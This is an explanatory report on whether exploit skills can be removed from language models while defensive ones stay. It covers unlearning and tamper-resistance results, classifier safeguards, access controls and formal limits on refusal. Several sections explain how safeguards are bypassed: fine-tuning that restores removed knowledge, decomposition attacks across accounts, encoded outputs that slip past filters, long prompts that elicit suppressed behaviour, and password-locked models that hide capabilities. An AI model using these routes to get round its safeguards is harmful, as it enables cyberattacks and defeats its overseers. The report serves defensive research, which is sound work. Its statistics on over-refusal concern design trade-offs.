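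This kind of test can't measure exploit skill. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from their version of WMDP because practice at one task helps with the next, so they couldn't have told whether retraining had recovered a skill or taught it anew. They say the test wouldn't work for an ability such as coding. Their results are therefore strong evidence that these unlearning methods hid facts, but only indirect evidence about exploit skill.

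### How quickly removed knowledge came back

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight removal methods on Llama 3 8B, using the biology part of WMDP. It tests each altered model with five kinds of hostile prompt and six kinds of tampering, which covers both retraining and direct changes to a model's hidden states. The table shows the best version of each model. Exam scores are percentages, and guessing would score 25%. Writing quality is a mark out of ten for longer answers.

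| Method | Biology exam | After the best hostile prompt | After the best tampering | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
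| Tamper-resistant training | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack and project | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Tampering with the weights after circuit breaking raised the score by 40 points, about nine-tenths of what the method had removed. The best prompt raised it by two points, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have thought the method nearly perfect.

No retraining run lasted more than 16 updates or used more than 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. Most of these methods did very little to make the knowledge hard to restore.

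These results come from one fairly small model and one subject, biology. Che and colleagues didn't test facts about hacking, but there is no obvious reason why those would be harder to bring back.

In the same experiments, Che and colleagues made 65 altered models, and on 64 of them the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much capability as the best hostile prompt. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team hadn't seen, and retraining did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer testing a closed model can't try every possible prompt, but these results suggest that a short retraining run might give a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract.

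### Training a model to resist retraining

The table's row for tamper-resistant training looks different from the others. In this method, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful retraining while training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated retraining achieves less.

The model did resist retraining. Only one of nine retraining runs raised the biology score by more than ten points, and the highest score after any tampering was 36%. But the model often could no longer write fluent text, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable". A model in that state would be useless for repairing software. Che and colleagues trained most of their tamper-resistant models themselves, so part of the damage may come from their settings rather than the method.

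Other testers have also doubted how long such protection lasts. Casper and colleagues write that papers introducing new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps of retraining, and those that hold out tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Deeb and Roger, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their own method was vulnerable to one widely used form of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also tested a model protected by representation noising, another method meant to survive retraining, and recovered as much accuracy as they did from the original model.

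Casper and colleagues suggest that these defences fail partly because developers train them against too narrow a range of attacks, so a broader range might help. But they also raise the possibility that no method applied after the main training can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They note that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

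If hidden knowledge stays in the weights after unlearning, a developer could discard those weights and train a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tests this using distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The teacher is an unlearned model, and the student starts with random weights. Because the student learns only from what the teacher produces, it shouldn't pick up knowledge that the teacher still holds but no longer expresses.

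They found that the student kept the wanted abilities and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted ones. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so they also tried a method that needs less. They partly corrupted the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trained the model to imitate the uncorrupted version. Adding more noise made the removal last longer, but repairing the model then took more computing power. In small tests with languages and arithmetic, the removal at the strongest setting withstood retraining for about as long as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text.

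That is a better result than most attempts to protect existing weights have produced. However, distillation makes a removal more durable without making it more selective. If the teacher can still find a missing length check and write a file that triggers the bug, the student will learn both skills, because defenders want them. If unlearning had damaged the teacher's ability to patch code, the student would copy that damage too.

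### Gradient Sealing

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues try to make a model's weights slow to learn a forbidden subject. They call the goal preemptive unlearning because it also covers subjects the model doesn't know yet.

Their definition starts with a set of retraining procedures that an attacker might use. The developer then picks three numbers: the highest acceptable score on the forbidden subject, the lowest general score at which a model still counts as useful, and the largest drop in general ability the developer will accept in the released model. The model is preemptively unlearned if its general ability has fallen by no more than the permitted drop, and if no procedure in the set can raise its score on the forbidden subject above the limit while keeping its general score above the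 minimum.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a general test. The developer allows a three-point drop at release, counts a model as useful only if it scores at least 54% on that test, and sets a ceiling of 35% on the forbidden subject. The released model scores 58% on the general test. If an attacker can retrain it to score 44% on the forbidden subject and 56% on the general test, the defence has failed. If the retraining also lowers the general score to 40%, the attack doesn't count.

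Li, Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that destroy the model's general ability, because the resulting model may have fitted the attacker's examples without using anything left in the weights. But an attacker who wants a model that writes browser exploits may not care if it loses its knowledge of history and law.

#### How it works

Each layer of the models they used contains thousands of gates. A gate takes in a number, $u$, and passes on $\phi(u)$:

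$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training scales each update to the weights that feed a gate by the slope of $\phi$ at $u$. The slope is 0.5 when $u$ is 0 but only about −0.05 when $u$ is −4, so weights that feed a gate at −4 get updates about a tenth as large. Gradient Sealing tries to move the right gates into that flat region in three stages.

1. Train a disposable copy of the model briefly on sample text about the forbidden subject, and note which gates' inputs rise the most.
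2. Discard the copy and go back to the original weights.
3. Train the original to suppress forbidden answers, to keep its ordinary ones, and to push the chosen gates below a threshold, $\tau$, whenever it processes forbidden text.

The penalty for the last of these is the average of $\max(0,\, u-\tau)^2$ over the chosen gates. If $\tau$ is −4, a gate at −1 adds 9 to the sum and a gate at −5 adds nothing.

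Li, Wang and colleagues prove that one small step of retraining can raise a model's score on the forbidden subject only in proportion to the part of the training signal that lies along directions relevant to that subject. The proof covers a single step and assumes that those directions capture everything that affects the score. It allows wanted skills to depend on the same directions. If the gates that respond to exploit code also respond to regression tests for patches, sealing them would make the model slow to learn both.

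#### What the tests found

The cybersecurity test used only the WMDP exam and one model, Zephyr-7B. The defender and the attacker each had a different set of 500 documents about hacking. After 125 steps of retraining, the unprotected model scored 43.8% and the sealed one 30.2%. The model scored 31.1% with the next best method, which penalises it for giving forbidden answers, and 32.5% with RMU.

Gradient Sealing's lead over the next best method is less than one point on an exam with 1,987 questions, and each method ran only once, so the lead could easily be luck. A different method did slightly better than Gradient Sealing when measured by the highest exam score that retraining reached while the model kept 90% of its original general ability.

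The retraining was probably also much weaker than it could have been. In the biology version of the test, a model treated with RMU still scored only 34.8% after 125 steps, whereas Che and colleagues brought an RMU model's score back up to 57% in at most 16 steps. The two teams used different base models and texts, but a difference this large suggests that the newer test was fairly easy on every method.

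Zephyr already knew the material in the cyber exam, so that experiment measured whether removal lasts. To test whether sealing could prevent new learning, Li, Wang and colleagues used facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. Each model's score was the share of an answer, counting back from the end, that it predicted without a mistake. Sealing helped on most of the models, but it gave no protection on the largest, Qwen3.5-9B. After five passes through the attacker's examples, the unprotected model scored 90.9% and the sealed model scored 92.9%. The sealed model scored only 45.1% when the defender had trained on exactly the examples that the attacker later used, but a developer can't count on knowing those examples in advance.

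In a smaller Qwen model, retraining partly reopened the gates. The average size of the slope on the attacker's text was 0.400 in the original model, 0.308 after sealing and 0.374 after ten passes of retraining, so retraining reversed about 70% of the reduction.

People could still fine-tune the sealed models on harmless material, which a developer of open models would want. After training on economics, three sealed models predicted economics text almost as well as unprotected ones. But nobody asked a sealed model to write an exploit or repair a flaw. The cyber experiment used a retain set of ordinary security text that was built for WMDP but not used in WMDP's own method. A general knowledge test was the only measure of what the model kept, though, so we don't know whether the security text protected any defensive skill.

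### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that no protection will last, retrain the model as an attacker would, and see how dangerous it gets. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in a study by Wallace and colleagues, published in August 2025. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

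Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse on OpenAI's cyber evaluations than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's test gives direct evidence about attacking skill, which the unlearning papers mostly lack. It doesn't establish the worst case, because someone with better data or more computing power might get further than OpenAI did. The result also depended on how capable gpt-oss already was. A similar test of the open models of 2026 would be more worrying, since at least one of them, Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Fable 5 episode without any retraining. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported a test like this before release.

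The test also didn't measure whether gpt-oss would stay bad at attack while remaining good at defence. OpenAI was trying to show only that the model wouldn't become dangerous enough to matter. Developers can rely on that argument only while their open models are fairly weak.

### A good programmer is a good starting point

The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining unusually well, probably because the retraining had to teach them much of the subject from scratch. A model useful to defenders can't have a similar gap in its security knowledge, because it has to understand unfamiliar code and trigger the flaws it repairs. Anyone who retrains it to write exploits starts with those skills in place and only has to teach it the later steps.

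Those steps are also easier to practise than dangerous biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, while checking a biological procedure may require a laboratory.

Even if a removal method worked so well that restoring exploit skill took as much training as teaching it from scratch, that might not be much. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 became much better at exploits than Opus 4.8 without targeted cyber training. If general improvement brings that much exploit skill, even removing it completely would protect less as models got better at programming.

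No experiment here measures the cost of retraining. Retraining a very large model takes hardware and expertise that most criminals don't have. But the developer has to anticipate every kind of retraining before release, while an attacker can try one after another on a copy the developer can no longer change. The developer could make the attacker's job harder by publishing a model that is worse at programming, but defenders would then have to use the same model to patch their software.

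## If the line is not in the weights, where do developers draw it?

A company that keeps its weights private can leave a skill in the model and control who uses it. Anthropic does this with its strongest models, selling access to the same weights to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted defenders as Mythos 5. Both cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens, according to The Hacker News (2026).

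Without the classifiers, the two products behave almost identically. In a general test of harmful prompts, Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to 97.1% of requests and Fable 5 to 96.9%, a difference within Anthropic's reported margin of error. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the classifiers on did about as well on cyber tests as the weaker Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions.

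### What happens to a request

Anthropic describes a two-stage system for Opus 5. A probe, a small program that reads the model's hidden states, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a language model trained to classify such conversations. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

Anthropic doesn't publish the probe's design. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the probe's weights are (2, −1) and its threshold is 4. A hidden state of (3, 1) gives 5, so the probe flags it, while (2, 1) gives 3 and passes. A linear probe takes very little computing power compared with running the model, so a company can run it on every request and use the slower classifier only on the few that look suspicious.

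To train the classifiers, Anthropic used cyber exchanges that broke its rules, variations that imitated jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these could enable widespread abuse.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the app notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Decoder reports that developers who connect their own software to the model get no substitute answer unless they turn on this fallback. Opus 4.8 is a much weaker attacker than Mythos 5, but it built some working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) goes too far in stating that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests.

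The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic does this deliberately and calls it a safety margin. For example, if 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a lenient threshold might catch 90 of them and wrongly block 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 requests. A stricter threshold might catch 99 and wrongly block 5%, which is 495. The stricter threshold would therefore stop nine more harmful requests but block 396 more harmless ones.

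Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but thought releasing the model's other abilities justified it. The margin also makes small jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic counts the technique in the Amazon report among these small jailbreaks.

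### Where the line falls among security tasks

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
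| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic sorts tasks largely by how much more they help attackers than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. For high-risk dual-use tasks, it says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who does it and with what authorisation. It plans to block these tasks on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

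Part of this boundary depends on other companies' products. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily do it, so the same behaviour can move to a lower category without any change to Fable 5. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but today every scanner detects the flaw.

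Anthropic drew a different line for Opus 5. Anyone can use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but classifiers block vulnerability scanning of compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit generation, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a compiled program, or binary, is the version a computer runs. Much commercial software reaches customers only as a binary, so someone who has the source code is more likely to be one of the software's developers than someone who has only the binary.

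The type of file is therefore a clue to who is asking, but an imperfect one. Anyone can download open-source code, and a hospital that wants to check software it has bought may have only the binary. thezvi observes that the rule favours companies that share only binaries. The rule also treats finding vulnerabilities in source code differently from finding them in binaries, although once the model has worked out what a binary does, spotting a missing length check takes much the same understanding in either.

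The release of Opus 5 also shrank the high-risk category for Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so Fable 5 could now find few flaws that no other widely available model could. thezvi reasonably asks why Anthropic couldn't apply the new line to Fable 5 too.

### What the narrower line changed

Anthropic expected the new classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, Anthropic reports that the classifiers flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls and 42% of Fable 5's. They intervened in 4% of Opus 5's attempts and 26% of Fable 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers.

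FrontierBench is a general science and engineering test, with tasks such as physics simulation and computational biology, so presumably nearly all of these flags were false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say which classifiers fired. Fable 5 also had stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5, which may explain part of the difference. The figures show that Fable 5's safeguards interfered with ordinary technical work, but they don't measure how often the safeguards blocked defenders.

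False alarms probably lowered Fable 5's score as well. It scored 33.7% on FrontierBench, against 44.4% for Opus 5. In a quarter of Fable 5's attempts, part of the work went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% by itself. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations had the same trouble and couldn't evaluate the model fully. It gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, a task that resembles the reverse engineering attackers do.

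The loss in performance from safeguards can be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and it attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

Opus 5's classifiers also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's, and Anthropic reports that they still caught nearly the same share of harmful requests. Anthropic shows both results only in charts, and a language model judged which coding sessions were defensive. In a separate test of hostile prompting, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to Opus 5, see which ones the classifiers blocked, and go back to try again, but it rarely succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 100 hours and completed one sample task, using a prompt that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. A well-funded attacker could spend far longer.

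### Checking who is asking

A bank's hired tester and a thief can type the same request, so neither a trained refusal nor a classifier that reads only the conversation can tell them apart. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, therefore argues that developers should check credentials from outside the conversation that are harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, such as membership of a recognised institution.

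In Wybitul's scheme, a classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, and the system would release the answer only if the user had the credentials for that category. Most answers would need no credentials, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. The scheme addresses attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because each question about a restricted subject would trigger the check.

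Checking credentials would help, but less than the paper's title suggests. A credential is evidence about a person, not about how they will use the next answer. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy and unequal access, and presents the scheme as an untested concept.

Anthropic now runs a similar program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Applicants provide details for an identity check, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could compel an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

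These checks provide facts that the request doesn't contain, but they don't establish that the bank hired this tester. Anthropic therefore limits approval by default to an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so a security company must apply again for each service it offers to customers. Anthropic also monitors approved users and can withdraw their access.

These restrictions can still block defenders. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026), an application security site, describes asking Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code, then being blocked and given a link to the programme. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use of Fable 5, yet it warns on its October page that classifiers on its public models may interrupt malware analysis.

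thezvi finds it baffling that Hugging Face, whose staff were blocked while they responded to a break-in, hadn't obtained an exemption. That's fair criticism of a large AI company. But Anthropic now aims to decide applications within seven business days, which is far too slow for a small organisation that learns about the programme during an attack.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 on a business customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who managed to submit somebody else's code, but they would have to build the exploits some other way.

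### Do filters show that the weights can't be separated?

Anthropic may rely on filters because it can't separate attack from defence in the weights. It had a reason to try, because if Fable 5's weights had lacked exploit skill, rewording a request couldn't have unlocked it, and the government would have had less cause for the June directive. Unlearning also costs far less than training another large model, so expense alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left the skill in. Anthropic did try to reduce cyber skills in Opus 4.7, but it released that model with classifiers as well.

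Even if separation worked, developers would have good reason to use filters, which are quicker to change than weights. Anthropic trained its new cyber classifier in less than three weeks in June and later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifiers to block fewer benign requests. Some sensible rules would need constant updating. Irregular suggests that a developer might block exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most systems have patched. Retraining a large model every time a flaw moved from one group to the other would be impractical.

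A developer can also switch a filter off for vetted users. Wybitul points out that unlearning takes a capability away from everyone, whatever their purpose. Even if a developer could remove exploit skill perfectly, it would still need a second model for penetration testers. Training one is inconvenient but feasible, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber as a separate, more permissive model.

The third advantage is that a filter doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model that vetted users get. Public users lose some ability through false alarms, as the FrontierBench scores suggest, but the developer can restore it by adjusting the filter's threshold, which would be easier than reversing damage from unlearning.

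In addition to using filters, Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, as OpenAI did with Sol. Part of the line is therefore already in the weights, at least for refusal.

We would expect developers to use filters even if the skills were separable, so their use of filters is only weak evidence that the skills are inseparable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported removing exploit skill from a leading model and showing that the model could still patch vulnerabilities, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But this could mean that they tried and failed, or that filters worked well enough that they didn't try very hard.

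### What the probe reveals about the model

Anthropic's first-stage probe uses the model's own hidden states. It can work only if those states differ between at least some of the requests Anthropic wants to block and those it wants to allow, so the model must represent part of the distinction. This is encouraging for selective refusal.

The probe might be detecting the difference between exploit writing and code review, or something cruder, such as the difference between security and other subjects. Anthropic doesn't publish the probe's accuracy without the second classifier. Wybitul also cautions that detecting a concept with a probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

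The probe is even weaker evidence about selective capability, because a model could recognise every request for an exploit and still use the same knowledge to write both the exploit and the patch.

Wybitul proposes to connect recognition to skill by using gradient routing to store restricted knowledge in a small module. The model would have to activate the module to use that knowledge, and activating it would trigger the credential check. A developer who used this method to separate attack from defence would face the same labelling problem as with masking, because public records of flaws and repairs teach both.

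## Is there a proof that separation is impossible?

Several papers each prove that some method of controlling a language model must fail, but none of them proves Moussouris's claim about capability. There is, however, a firm mathematical limit on selective refusal, and it also applies to filters.

### What weights can certainly do

A network can give unrelated outputs for two inputs that differ by one word. Developers cap prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though astronomically large. In principle, a table could list a good patch for every request to repair a program and a useless answer for every request for an exploit, and a large enough network could reproduce that table.

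Such a table would patch perfectly and never produce an exploit, although nobody could build or store it, and people could still read its patches to learn where the flaws were. So no proof can rule out such weights at every size. A proof would have to involve some limit on the size of the model, its training data or the training method.

In a practical example, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Each model learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. For programming, the strong model had seven billion weights and the weak one had one billion. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked the ability to explain what is wrong with a piece of code, which is close to vulnerability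 discovery.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the skill, such as one that includes a dictionary for a translation task, does not count. A password-locked model possesses the capabilities it shows only when given the password. It therefore shows that weights can hold selective behaviour, but it is not an example of selective capability.

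The lock was also easy to remove by fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, although a multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers didn't try to make the locks resist jailbreaks.

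In a variation closer to the security problem, the researchers gave each subject its own password. The locks worked less well, especially where the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. Training on one subject also often unlocked others. A lock on exploit development that left patching open might have both problems, but the researchers did not test one.

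### The limit set by identical requests

A password works because it gives the model information that the rest of the request lacks. Without such information, a model can't treat an attacker and a defender differently when they send the same request. Attackers' and defenders' requests usually overlap only in part, and the size of the overlap limits how well any refusal rule can separate the two groups.

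Let $P_A(x)$ be the share of attackers' requests that take the form $x$, and $P_D(x)$ the same share for defenders. Here $x$ includes everything the system can see, such as earlier messages. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the system refuses $x$. It then refuses a share $A$ of attackers' requests and a share $D$ of defenders' requests, and the difference between the two is

$$A - D = \sum_x r(x)\,[P_A(x) - P_D(x)] \;\le \sum_{x:\,P_A(x) > P_D(x)} [P_A(x) - P_D(x)].$$

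The inequality holds because the best a rule can do is refuse every request that is more common among attackers and answer all the others. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the attackers' excess on some requests equals the defenders' excess on the rest. The right-hand side is therefore half the sum of all the absolute differences:

$$A - D \le d, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x) - P_D(x)|.$$

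Mathematicians call $d$ the total variation distance. It is 0 if attackers and defenders send exactly the same mix of requests, and 1 if they have no requests in common. The table gives an invented example.

| Request | Attackers | Defenders | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| Write a file that triggers this flaw | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| Fix this code | 30% | 50% | −20 |

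Here $d$ is half of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. A model that refuses only the exploit requests rejects 40% of attackers' requests and 10% of defenders', a gap of 0.3, which is the largest possible.

Suppose a government requires the model to refuse 95% of attackers' requests. If the distance is 0.3, the model must also refuse at least 65% of defenders' requests. The share is higher for the requests in this table. The model would have to refuse every request for an exploit or a trigger file and five-sixths of the requests to fix code, which would block about 92% of defenders' requests. The model could refuse 95% of attackers' requests and only 1% of defenders' only if the distance were at least 0.94.

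These numbers are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured $d$ for real security requests, and doing so would be hard because attackers don't identify themselves. Attackers can also reduce $d$ by copying the way defenders write.

The bound holds whether the refusal comes from the weights, a safety classifier or both. It also applies to a probe that reads the model's hidden states, because the model computes those states from the same request. Better training can only bring a rule closer to the bound. A filter can do better than the weights only if it has more information about the user, for example through the access tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

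A longer record also helps. If each request had a distance of 0.3 and a user's requests were independent, five requests together could have a distance of at most 0.83 (1 − 0.7⁵). A company that watches accounts for weeks could therefore separate users it couldn't separate on their first request, unless they keep opening new accounts.

So Irregular was right that every refusal policy blocks some legitimate work or lets some attacks through, provided that attackers and legitimate users make some of the same requests.

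The bound limits how well a system can sort people, but a developer can still withhold one kind of help from everyone. Even if attackers copied defenders' requests exactly, so that $d$ was 0, a model that answered only with patches would give them only patches. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this approach, judging each request on several measures of how it helps attack and defence instead of by its topic. In the invented example, a patch-only model wouldn't fulfil the 10% of defenders' requests that ask for an exploit.

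### When attackers are rare

If attackers are rare, even a system that separates them from defenders very well will refuse more defenders than attackers. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a system refuses 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its 1,098 refusals go to legitimate users.

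This example is also illustrative, and it is easy to misread. The system refuses only 1% of defenders' requests, a lower false refusal rate than Campbell and colleagues reported for older models. The 91% shows how little the company can infer about a user from a refusal. If it banned everyone whose request the system refused, most of them would be innocent.

To make half of the refusals correct, the company would have to cut false refusals to about 0.1% while still catching 99% of attacks. By the bound above, that requires a distance of nearly 0.99. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single successful attack does compared with a delayed repair, and a theorem can't determine that.

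### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases its best-known argument on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. The theorem applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as ever deleting a user's files. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

A program might run a long calculation and delete files only if the calculation finishes. To judge the program, you would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and no general method can determine that. So a filter that reads code can't correctly recognise every piece of malware.

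Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. They argue, correctly, that checking what programs do is still hard in practice, as antivirus companies know. But the theorem only rules out a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter could still be right about nearly all code, or refuse any code it could not classify, which would cause some false refusals. The same theorem rules out a program that can always determine whether a patch works, but developers still test patches.

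They also prove a result for systems of limited size. A user could ask a model to encode its answer in a way that only the user can reverse. A filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish ordinary text from a disguised attack, so to block everything that might decode into something harmful, it would have to block every answer.

This proof assumes a model that will carry out any encoding the user describes, and it covers only filters that see only the answer. The model works out the answer before encoding it, so the proof doesn't rule out training the weights to refuse at that point. Glukhov and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use a model's internal representations.

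### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Their third argument is more relevant to security. A user can ask for several harmless pieces of code in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A rule that judges each piece alone gives no grounds to refuse any of them. This method works against refusal trained into the weights as well as against filters.

It is also relevant to capability, since a model that could write none of the pieces would be a poor programmer. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user has to know which pieces to request and how to fit them together. In exploit development, that is often the hard part. The agents in the test by Peng and colleagues identified many flaws in smart contracts but never combined the steps of a theft. So a user who can get the pieces from a model is still a long way from having an exploit.

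*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a company would have to give up to stop this kind of attack if the attacker spreads the requests over accounts the company can't connect. It assumes the company has every advantage except knowing who will combine the answers.

In the simplest case, 91 forbidden tasks need 365 pieces in total, and each piece also has one ordinary user who wants it. The defender can stop a task by withholding one of its pieces, but can't tell the attacker's request for that piece from the ordinary user's, so it must refuse both. Stopping every task therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or about 25%.

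If the attacker makes one attempt at each piece and the defender blocks a share $b$ of the legitimate requests, the best possible defence leaves the attacker with a success rate of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{365\,b}{91}\right).$$

At a limit of 1%, the attacker's success rate comes to 96%. If the attacker can try each piece up to five times, a more general formula gives a success rate above 99%.

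In experiments with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces, none of ten defences stopped the attacks while staying within both that 1% limit and a 0.5% limit on blocking unrelated traffic. Sun and colleagues also prove that extra signals computed from the requests, including classifier scores and hidden states, can't reveal who is pooling the answers.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of request look alike in every visible respect. If ordinary users keep returning through recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, a good defence can exist, at least against an attacker who doesn't retry. This supports checking identities, but it doesn't show whether a developer could remove a skill from the weights, because the researchers assume throughout that the model can write every piece.

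### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study what happens when training makes a behaviour unlikely without removing it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ produces the unwanted behaviour, $P_+$ produces the wanted kind, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the unwanted source before anyone types a prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the balance between them. The odds that the model continues in the unwanted way become

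$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that the unwanted source would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards that source. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources differ enough for each added sentence to multiply these odds by at least $e^{\beta}$ on average. They prove that some prompt of about this many sentences will then bring out the behaviour:

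$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average score for the behaviour must come to the unwanted source's worst-case level. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The formula then gives 8.8, so nine sentences are enough. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the number of sentences needed rises only to 13. Training that only makes a behaviour rarer is therefore a weak defence against a user who can write long prompts.

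The researchers tested the idea on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Nobody can extract the real unwanted source, so they fine-tuned separate copies of the model as stand-ins. Prompts written by these copies overcame the original model's training within a few sentences. They tested two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are attitudes rather than skills.

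The theorem concerns a model's willingness to behave badly under hostile prompts. It weakens the case for relying on refusal training, unless the developer limits prompt length or otherwise controls the model while it runs. But it assumes the model already contains a source of the unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't apply where training has removed that source.

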